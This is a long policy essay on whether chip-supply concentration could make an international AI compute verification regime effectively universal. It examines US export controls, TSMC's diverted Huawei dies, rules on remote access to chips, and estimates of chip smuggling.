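# Universal Compute Verification and the Concentration of Advanced Chip Production

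## Compute verification, universality and the chip supply chain

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which companies mount in servers and install by the thousand in data centres. A compute verification regime would be a set of rules on those chips and their use, with a way for outsiders to check that everyone follows them. No such international regime exists yet, though researchers have worked out many of the parts.

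A state that stays out of such an agreement can do whatever the members have given up. Some people think AI chips are a special case because so few firms and states can make them. They argue that if the makers refuse to supply anyone who rejects the rules, even a state that never signs may be bound by them. Others reply that chips cross borders despite restrictions, that old chips keep working, and that a determined state will learn to make its own. The dispute is over whether offering or refusing chips can substitute for universal membership.

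### Why compute

The usual case for checking compute comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compare the inputs to an AI model (data, algorithms, compute and the people who combine them) and find four properties that compute has to a high degree and the other inputs mostly lack.

Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large building that needs a lot of power and cooling. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip occupied by one user's calculation can't run another's at the same time. Algorithms are harder to restrict because they are easy to copy once published. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute is also quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and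 look up the speed, memory and bandwidth of each type, whereas nobody has a good way to measure the talent of a research team. Finally, a handful of firms control the supply of chips, which makes the other properties easier to exploit.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, also argues that compute is necessary for frontier development. The compute used to train the most capable models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, so a developer without chips cannot keep up.

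Detectability and quantifiability both have limits. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding the building does not reveal which models run in it. Counting chips measures capacity, but developers get more from the same capacity as algorithms improve. A cap on training FLOP (single arithmetic operations) therefore permits more capable models each year unless someone lowers it. Some narrow but dangerous systems need little compute, so no rule about large data centres would catch them.

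### What inspectors would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checks on declared and undeclared uses of chips. When a developer declares a use, inspectors need to establish that the model came from the process the developer describes, and then that it meets the rules, for instance by passing a particular safety test. Undeclared uses are harder to check. Inspectors have to account for all the working time of every known data centre to rule out secret training runs there. They also have to be confident that nobody owns a data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that they don't know about.

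Production matters most for the search for hidden chips. Informants or satellite images might lead inspectors to a concealed site, but only a count of chips leaving the factory would tell them how many are missing. An international chip registry, which Sastry and colleagues list among their policy options, would provide that count. The factory would register each chip, every seller would record where it went, and the data centre would confirm its arrival.

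Later checks cover how the chips are used. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one scheme in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notice before granting access. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to uses of thousands of chips over several months, which excludes small users. Their tools include devices that tap the network between chips, power meters, staff interviews, whistleblower protection, ordinary espionage, and security features inside the chips themselves. They think states could eventually become confident in a combination of these, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technical tools.

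### Three things "universal" can mean

A regime has universal membership when every state has joined it. It has universal coverage when inspectors know of every relevant chip and can check it, regardless of which states have joined. It has effective universality when no actor outside the regime can gather enough compute to do what the regime forbids. An actor counts as outside if the checks do not cover it, even if its government has joined.

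None of these guarantees the others, as some hypothetical cases show. Suppose every state signs, but the treaty creates no record of chips sold before it took effect. A firm keeps 50,000 old chips in an undeclared building and trains a forbidden model on them. The regime has universal membership but neither coverage nor effective universality.

Suppose one large state refuses to sign but accepts seals and inspectors on its chips, because the manufacturers will sell on no other terms. The inspectors know of every chip in the world, but the state owns a million of them and can train whatever it likes on the day it breaks the seals. Complete coverage gives the regime a warning in this case but doesn't prevent the training.

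Finally, suppose that a dozen states stay out of the regime, and that their universities and small firms hold a few thousand unregistered chips in total. Nobody in those states could finish a forbidden training run, so the regime is effectively universal even though some states are not members and some chips are not registered.

Those who rely on chip supply aim for effective universality, mainly through coverage. Membership matters to them only where it helps achieve that goal. This goal is much less demanding than a treaty that every government ratifies, but it is also less stable, since it can lapse if outsiders acquire more chips, even if nobody leaves or breaks a promise.

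### One chip, from design to data centre

Take a processor from Nvidia, the Californian company that leads the market, on its way to an American cloud provider.

Nvidia designs the chip but owns no factory. Such a design keeps thousands of engineers busy for years, and they rely on specialised software from a few suppliers. Two American companies, Cadence and Synopsys, and the British company Arm together hold more than 60 per cent of the market for that software, according to *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a background note for the OECD (Jackson and Hogg, 2025).

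Comparing chip designers requires a common unit, because a newer chip may do the work of several older ones. The H100-equivalent expresses each chip's peak speed as a multiple of one Nvidia H100. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the fourth quarter of 2025, or 65.5 per cent of the total for five large designers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. All but Huawei are American, so US firms designed about 97 per cent of that total. These shares are changing. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom, the American firm that supplies Google's chips, doubled its shipments of them between the second and third quarters of 2026.

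Nvidia sends the finished design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. For AI processors, that foundry is almost always TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC's share of the contract foundry market reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9 per cent and SMIC of China 5.4 per cent, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026).

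These figures cover all chips, including many unrelated to AI. TSMC's position is much stronger in advanced chips. Jackson and Hogg cite an estimate of 90 per cent for its share of the most advanced chips, and a 2024 statement by TSMC's leadership that 99 per cent of the world's AI accelerators use its technology. The second figure is the relevant one for verification, but it is TSMC's own and two years old.

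TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that foundries use to print circuits fine enough for the latest processors. Nikon and Canon also make lithography machines, but neither has managed to make an EUV version. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and ASML itself depends on outside suppliers, including a subsidiary of the German optics firm Carl Zeiss in which ASML holds a 24.9 per cent stake. Sastry and colleagues note that some analysts believe a foundry could make high-end chips without EUV, though considerably less efficiently.

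High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor, and without it a modern AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took 50 per cent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in The Korea Herald's *Samsung narrows gap with SK hynix in HBM market in Q2* (2026). The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because of rounding. Samsung may have overtaken SK hynix since. Bernstein analysts used South Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*).

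The next step is packaging, in which a factory joins the processor to its memory, encloses them and tests the result. Specialists such as ASE in Taiwan, Amkor in the United States and JCET in China have traditionally done this work, but TSMC, Samsung and Intel increasingly do it themselves for AI chips. Reliable market shares for packaging are hard to find, which is a problem for any plan to use it as a checkpoint.

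Server manufacturers then mount the packaged chips on boards and assemble the boards into racks with power, cooling and networking. Many companies in many countries can do this, so this step is unlikely to be a bottleneck.

Compute in data centres is also concentrated, both in ownership and in location. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of global compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

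### The smallest coalition that could reach everyone

The argument for chip leverage is that if every advanced AI chip has to pass through a step that only a few firms can perform soon enough to matter, the states that host those firms can require them to attach conditions to every sale. A buyer would have to register the chip, admit inspectors, and resell only to someone who accepts the same terms. Anyone who wants chips would then have to follow the rules, whether or not they are a signatory. The coalition needs only the host states, so its minimum size is the number of host states at whichever indispensable step has the fewest. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes a milder version of the claim, that concentration lets a verification system start with the agreement of fewer players.

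On the figures above, the smallest coalition might be a single state. The Netherlands hosts the only seller of EUV machines, though Germany could presumably obstruct the supply of optics. Taiwan is in nearly the same position for making AI processors. Memory would require two states, South Korea and the United States, and design would require only the United States, or very nearly so.

Market share is only a rough guide to a country's power over chip supply, which depends on whether a buyer who is refused can go elsewhere. TSMC's 99 per cent share would give Taiwan less power if Samsung or Intel could take over the orders within a year, and both are trying to win such work. ASML's customers have no other supplier. Companies' shares can also change without affecting a government's power. Samsung's share of the memory market rose from 21 to 33 per cent in one quarter, but mostly at the expense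 of SK hynix, so South Korea's control of that market hardly changed.

The steps with the fewest suppliers are also far removed from the conduct the regime is meant to govern. ASML sells machines to foundries, and a foundry can use the same machine to make phone processors. For a Dutch condition to bind an AI developer, ASML would have to impose it on TSMC, TSMC on Nvidia, Nvidia on the server maker, and so on down to whoever rents the finished machine, with somebody checking at each handover. Refusing to sell a lithography machine also works slowly, because it limits the chips a foundry can make in later years but doesn't affect chips already in use. Memory makers are closer to the product, since so much of the memory they stack ends up in AI hardware, but a coalition built on memory needs two governments to agree.

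The argument has two weak points. The first is that a host state may itself refuse to join. Concentration gives the few hosts power over everyone else, but it also gives each of them something like a veto. A refusal by the United States would be the most serious, because its firms design nearly all the chips and its territory holds most of them. A regime could perhaps manage without a country that buys a few thousand chips a year. Without the United States, it would lack the state with the most compute in the world, and the remaining members could put pressure on Washington only by cutting off TSMC's processors, ASML's machines or Korean memory, which would do enormous harm to themselves. So chip leverage may extend an agreement among the hosts to other countries, but it cannot create that agreement.

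The other weak point is that a non-member may build a substitute, as China is doing with SMIC's factories and Huawei's designs. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of decoupling among the risks of governing AI through compute, and they note that the concentration of supply could change over time. Threatening to refuse a state chips gives it a reason to invest in its own production, and a stricter threat gives it a stronger reason. The leverage lasts only until the state can make enough chips to exceed the regime's limit, even if they are slower, more expensive and less energy-efficient than TSMC's.

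### Counting the compute outside

Both weak points, and the leaks that critics worry about, fit into a simple piece of bookkeeping. Call compute "outside" if the regime's checks do not reach it. Then, from one year to the next:

*outside stock next year = outside stock this year − retirements + diverted chips + chips made independently*

Retirements are chips that fail or are scrapped. Diverted chips come from the controlled supply and reach someone the rules exclude, for example in smuggled servers. Independent production consists of chips that non-members make for themselves.

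Suppose, using invented numbers, that outsiders begin the year with 200,000 H100-equivalents and lose 20,000 to retirement. Smugglers bring in 50,000, and a non-member's own factories make 70,000. The stock at the end of the year is 200,000 − 20,000 + 50,000 + 70,000 = 300,000.

The outsiders' compute can grow to 300,000 while their share of the world total falls. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, calculates that the total in existence has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the world total starts at a hypothetical 10 million and grows at the lower rate, it reaches 25 million by the end of the year. The outsiders' compute grows by half, from 200,000 to 300,000, but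 their share drops from 2 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

A falling share would reassure a government that mainly fears losing a race, but effective universality depends on the absolute amount. Suppose each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> over 100 days. If the regime forbids training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, an outsider needs some 29,000 chips to reach the limit in that time. That is a tenth of the outside stock of 300,000, and effective universality is lost as soon as one actor can assemble that many. If the limit is 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, a 100-day run takes 2.9 million chips, which nobody outside has. An actor that ran all 300,000 for 1,000 days would still just reach the limit, so a compute threshold with no limit on time protects less than it appears to.

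If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips from the latest two years account for 1 − 1/2.5², or 84 per cent, of all the compute ever sold, so the retirement term barely affects the global total. Epoch AI likewise observes of its own data that recent shipments would dominate the world's stock even if chips never wore out. Retirements could still matter a good deal to outsiders under an effective embargo, who cannot replace what breaks. Rapid growth would also help a new regime. If it registered every new chip from its first day, it would have most of the world's compute registered within two years, even if it never found a single older chip, provided that sales went on growing at this pace and the new chips stayed where it could monitor them.

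The equation treats membership as fixed, but a state that withdrew and expelled the inspectors would move its entire stock outside at once. The equation also doesn't account for who uses the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that developers can get around checks based on where chips are or where they were shipped by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. A non-member that does this adds nothing to the outside stock, and only checks on who is using the chips, and for what, would reveal it.

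## US export controls and the chips TSMC made for Huawei

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China and required factories in Taiwan and South Korea to observe the same restrictions. It did so without China's agreement, and the Taiwanese and South Korean governments did not write the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, runs the controls. They are the closest thing to a real-world test of using chip supply as leverage. In one very large failure, TSMC made two or three million processors that ended up with Huawei, apparently without knowing where they would go.

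### How American law reaches a Taiwanese factory

BIS claims authority over a processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer, even if the processor contains no American parts and never passes through an American port. It does so under the foreign direct product rule, which depends on the tools and know-how used to make a product. The version for AI chips is section 734.9(h) of the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules for goods with both civilian and military uses.

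When a foundry receives an order, it applies the rule in stages, starting with how the chip is made. The chip meets this first test if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the plant contains even one major piece of equipment that is. Almost every advanced chip meets it, because all leading foundries use etching, coating and inspection equipment from American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

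The foundry then compares the chip with the performance limits in category 3A090 of the US control list. (Category 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips.) The next step used to depend on where the chip was going and who owned the buyer. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, a 2025 plan to ration chips worldwide that the agency never enforced, extended this step to every destination. BIS cancelled most of the rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide reach, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

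A chip that meets these tests falls under US regulations, but its sale may still be allowed. The foundry has to check whether selling to that buyer in that country requires a licence. A buyer in Japan may not need one, while a buyer in China does.

Other versions of the rule apply to named companies. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign firms that can receive controlled goods only under a licence, and in 2020 it issued a foreign direct product rule for Huawei that ended TSMC's sales to the company that September. In October 2023 it added two Chinese designers of AI chips and their subsidiaries to the list, 13 entities in all. Foundries anywhere then needed a BIS licence to send them such chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

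TSMC obeys because the United States can fine it and, much worse, cut it off from American machines, spare parts and design software. So Washington has a hold on the foundry layer even though Taiwan hosts it, and the smallest coalition that could restrict advanced chips may be the United States alone. That hold has a limit. Fang-Wei Lin, a former TSMC lawyer, and Barath Harithas argue in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* that the controls will lose force if America's technological advantage erodes. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

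The United States has also preferred not to use this power against its allies. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) widened the rule again that December. The same package exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopt matching controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. I read this as bargaining backed by the US ability to act alone, since an ally can either police its own exporters or have Washington do it.

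### What counts as a controlled chip

The main measure in category 3A090 is total processing performance, or TPP. It is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

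A data-centre chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter part of the category, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. It is meant to stop designers from splitting one large processor into several small ones that each fall below the thresholds. Part 3A090.b covers somewhat weaker chips, and since December 2024 part 3A090.c has covered high-bandwidth memory.

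These limits are BIS's second attempt. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) calls the first controls a landmark in US–China relations. They applied only to chips that were both fast at calculation and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia promptly sold China the A800, which calculated as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults BIS for underestimating, in the 2022 limits, how far a developer could get with more chips of a weaker kind, and for relying on a link speed that manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the link test with the limits on TPP and density.

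From 17 November 2023, that revision also required a licence for chips bound for a subsidiary elsewhere if its parent company had headquarters in China, in Macau, or in one of the other countries that, like China, are under a US arms embargo. BIS calls the embargoed countries Country Group D:5, and they include Russia, Iran and North Korea. The AI Diffusion Rule then moved this requirement to another part of the regulations. When BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule, companies asked whether the older requirement had gone too (Holland & Knight, 2026). Exporters were unsure whether a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary, for example, could buy freely until 31 May 2026, when BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement still applied.

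In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for exports of the Nvidia H200 and similar chips to China with case-by-case review. The United States had begun refusing such exports less than four years earlier. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the US government takes a fee of 25 per cent of the price, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the level at which control begins. Exporters have to accept testing, a cap on volume and checks on their customers.

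### The dies in Huawei's processors

Huawei designs AI processors called Ascend, and TSMC made them until the 2020 rule stopped it from supplying Huawei. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining equipment maker Bitmain, faced no such ban and ordered dies from TSMC. A die is the single piece of silicon that carries a processor's circuits.

In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes electronic products apart to identify who made their components, found a TSMC die inside a Huawei Ascend 910B. TechInsights told TSMC, which informed the US government. Reuters reported that the die matched the design TSMC had been making for Sophgo, and that TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei. Reuters also reported that in November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips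 made on its 7-nanometre and finer processes. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

Estimates of the number of chips come from outside TSMC. Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in March 2025, citing government sources, that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had them all. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching the Sophgo design, most of which had probably reached Huawei.

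Even the lower number, two million dies, could make up to a million of Huawei's later Ascend 910C processors, each of which joins two dies in one package. Each processor has a peak speed of roughly 780 trillion operations a second, about 0.8 that of an H100, so a million would equal nearly 800,000 H100-equivalents. Packaging losses and memory shortages would reduce that, perhaps by a lot, but even a quarter of the maximum would be several times the roughly 29,000 needed for a 100-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

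US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the unlawful sales, and Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. TSMC's revenue in 2024 was about $90 billion, so a $1 billion fine would cost it around 1 per cent of a year's sales, which would be painful but would hardly threaten the company. TSMC probably went to the authorities so quickly less because of any fine than because it risked losing access to American equipment, which would threaten its business.

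The case casts doubt on the idea that a verification regime could rely on a near-monopoly foundry to track who uses its chips. TSMC knew the layout of the die, the number of wafers and the name of the firm that paid, but not the final user. The company said in its annual report for 2024 that its place in the supply chain limits what it can learn about who uses the finished products.

Perhaps TSMC should have known more. It had made Huawei's earlier Ascend processors, so it could presumably have compared the new layout with the old ones. And when a minor designer orders large AI dies by the million, a foundry ought to ask who is buying them. A verification regime could require foundries to make both checks, which would take little effort.

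A chip registry that covered only the factory would not have been enough, though, because it would have counted the dies accurately but listed them under the wrong company. To expose the diversion, someone would have had to track the dies through packaging and into servers, and notice that Sophgo was selling far fewer accelerators than that many dies would supply. The evidence came instead from an independent laboratory that opened a finished product. A verification regime could do the same deliberately by buying or seizing samples of chips in use and tracing them back to the foundry.

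Concentrated production made the supply easy to stop once the diversion was discovered. TSMC was the only foundry making the dies, so it could end the supply by itself, and Huawei could not take the design to another manufacturer of the same quality. If ten foundries had been able to make the die, Sophgo could have tried another. But stopping the supply did not affect the dies already delivered, which continue to work.

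### Who has to show what a chip is

Before 2025 a foundry could largely rely on its customer's description of a chip. In January of that year, BIS changed this with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. A foundry that makes a logic chip on a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or finer must now presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. Unless a trusted party shows otherwise, the foundry needs a licence wherever the rules require one for such a chip.

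There are three ways to show it, which BIS restates in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). A designer that BIS has approved, or that counts as authorised in the meantime, can vouch for its own chip. The foundry can instead package the chip and confirm that it has too few transistors to be a serious AI processor, or an outside packaging company approved by BIS can do both.

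The basic limit is 30 billion transistors. Lin and Harithas explain that it can rise to 40 billion, depending on the year of export and whether the package contains high-bandwidth memory. They compare this with an earlier standard of 50 billion transistors plus high-bandwidth memory.

Transistor count is a better measure than speed because a manufacturer can estimate it without trusting the designer. A 600-square-millimetre die, made on a process that fits 90 million transistors into each square millimetre, has about 54 billion transistors. That is well over the limit, whatever the designer says the chip is for. Transistors also need to be counted at the packaging stage, because a designer could order two dies of 27 billion transistors, each under the limit, and join them later.

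Sophgo's orders would have failed these tests. Lin and Harithas note that designers headquartered in China cannot become approved or authorised, and that BIS has approved no Chinese packaging company. Sophgo would have needed TSMC or an approved foreign packager to certify that the transistor count was within the limit, and a large AI die would have exceeded that limit. TSMC would then have had to apply for a licence and explain who wanted the chips.

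Under this arrangement, the designers and packagers supply the proof, but the foundry still does most of the compliance work. It collects the attestations, vets each designer with a know-your-customer form and reports to BIS. A foundry may be unable to export a phone or car chip that is far below the limit because no designer or packager with the required status has vouched for it. In April 2026, BIS postponed the deadline for designers' approval applications to 31 December 2026.

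For some designers, the interim final rule of 16 November 2026 closed two of the three routes for rebutting the presumption. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, the transistor count no longer rebuts it if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The only route left is the approved or authorised designer's own statement. The rule is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and splitting a processor into pieces that each stay under the limit. Some of the loss falls on firms that did nothing wrong, since six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean and had been handling small designers' chips through the routes now closed.

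Front companies are a general problem for controls that list firms by name. In 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to affiliates of listed firms, then suspended the change for a year in a final rule (2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless the agency extended it. Even in force, the change might not have caught Sophgo, which was a customer with a false story (if the American account is right) and not a Huawei subsidiary. The presumption about the chip is more robust than a list because it applies even when the foundry doesn't know who the customer really is.

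It still gives BIS information about the chip but very little about the user. An approved designer can sell a properly declared processor to a distributor who resells it, and BIS would see nothing wrong in the attestation or the transistor count.

### Renting chips abroad

Companies barred from buying chips can often rent access to them. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On that view, a Malaysian data centre could lawfully buy Nvidia chips and lease them to a Chinese developer that could not have imported them itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes such access as the "path of least resistance" for restricted firms.

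The House of Representatives passed a remedy, the Remote Access Security Act, on 12 January 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department power over remote access itself, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The administration acted in November without waiting for the bill to become law. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed the agency to issue it, which is unusual for a BIS regulation.

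The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), RIN 0694-AK50, took effect on 19 November. It controls the hardware itself, which avoids the old question of whether renting access to a chip is an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule also covers indirect access and access by subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. BIS will judge applications case by case.

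If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts serving Chinese ones on this scale, its owner or operator must then get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". According to Morrison Foerster, the control also applies to covered American items inside foreign-made equipment, because the usual exemption for products with a small share of US content does not apply. The firm also considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of past rentals contestable, so operators may well challenge them.

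"Significant" means more than 12 million units of TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s at 15,800 units each. At the sustained speed assumed earlier, that many H100s would take more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the threshold is low enough to stop a Chinese company from training a leading model in one foreign data centre without a licence.

The obvious response to the threshold is to spread the work across several data centres. The rule counts "linked" data centres together, meaning those that operators network to share resources and balance workloads as one system. A developer that wanted 29,000 H100s would have to find about 38 separate allotments of 760, and if it connected them well enough to train one model, the data centres might count as linked. Serving a finished model to users doesn't require those connections, because each data centre can handle its share of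 requests independently. I expect the threshold to restrict large training runs more than everyday use, though BIS means to limit both.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Legality therefore depends on what the chips are calculating. A cluster that ranks videos could train a language model on the same processors later the same day, and an exporter in another country would struggle to tell. BIS requires data centres, foreign foundries and exporters to investigate their customers and those customers' owners, but it does not station anyone on site.

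The new control also appears to leave out chips in the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and Wiley conclude that it narrows BIS's old position without fully overturning it. A Chinese developer might be able to rent a data centre in Virginia without anyone exporting anything. The Remote Access Security Act would address this case more directly.

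The rule's other main part now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting colleagues. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file the required reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. A Malaysian cloud provider therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor could install in Malaysia by filing reports.

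BIS also warns governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US control system. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that within two days of the rule's release, the two countries had agreed to follow up on arrangements for Singapore's continued "trusted access" to American technology. This agreement to keep talking suggests that a state which wants chips and has no substitute will negotiate quickly, but it does not prove that Singapore will accept stricter checks.

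### Refusing chips and checking their use

When the US government decides whether to license a chip export, it learns who is selling, who claims to be buying, and what the buyer says the chips are for. Once it approves the sale, it has no routine way to find out how the chips are used over the next five years. It knows even less about chips that a buyer obtains after being refused a licence, because that buyer has a strong reason to hide them.

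Compute verification requires information that export licensing does not provide, such as where chips are. The United States barred Huawei from buying these dies, but Huawei still obtained the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of H100s, which no inspector has the right to see. Selling Huawei the same dies on condition of inspection would have let inspectors know where they were, although it would also have strengthened a company that Washington regards as a military risk.

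Which of these is preferable depends on the aim. The US controls are meant to slow Chinese AI. Lin and Harithas call them "not walls, but speed bumps" and think they can at best buy time for the United States to extend its lead. By that standard, leaks are tolerable if China ends up with less compute than it would have had without the controls. Effective universality is a stricter test, and the controls could fail it because of a leak as large as Huawei's, even if China fell further behind.

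Some parts of the November rule could help a verification regime. The reports on exports to the five countries resemble the beginnings of a register, and BIS could in principle make a data centre's licence conditional on audits or meters. The control on later changes of use is even more useful because it establishes that an owner can have duties long after delivery. But the data would go only to the US government, which accepts no equivalent checks on its own data centres. China has little reason to cooperate and could fairly describe an American inspection scheme as espionage.

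When the United States decided in January 2026 to sell H200-class chips to China, Chinese demand gave it the leverage to ask for access to the data centres that received them. Instead it asked for testing, customer checks and a quarter of the revenue. The deal may have made commercial sense, but it used some of that leverage to get money. It also gave future treaty partners reason to wonder whether American terms would survive the next change of policy.

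## Smuggled servers and the Chip Security Act

The Huawei dies leaked at the foundry, where TSMC could end the supply by refusing one customer. Most smuggling cases that prosecutors and reporters have uncovered begin later, at the integration layer. Companies there mount finished processors in servers, resell them and install them in data centres, and no single firm can stop the trade.

In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives two reasons why chips are so easy to smuggle. American companies design most of the chips but foreign factories make them, so American officers have little chance to notice or stop a diverted shipment. The designer also often doesn't sell directly to the company that will use the chip. The chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor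 and a reseller, and it can be diverted to China at any of those sales.

Each firm in that chain knows its own supplier and customer. If a reseller lies, the designer's records can be accurate and still end with the wrong name, much as TSMC's did with Sophgo. Cutting off a dishonest reseller also achieves less than cutting off Sophgo did, because a new front company can buy the same servers from another distributor.

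Nvidia's public position on smuggling has changed considerably. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion and noted that one of the company's latest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips through a supply chain he called "complicated and vast", according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) also told the senators he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to customers it thought were diverting them. That could be true even if diversion is enormous, since the chips may be resold several times before reaching the customer who diverts them.

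### How many chips

CSET quotes an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner compares this to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. If each chip was about as fast as an H100, together they had about 15 per cent of the computing power Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

Nobody counted those chips, but indictments and press investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum. Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have built statistical models to estimate the rest, and the answer depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. For example, if the known schemes moved 50,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 if investigators had found half of all smuggling, but 500,000 if they had found only a tenth. Feldgoise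 uses the same two proportions to show how uncertain the total is.

The published ranges are wide. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for CNAS in 2025, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000.

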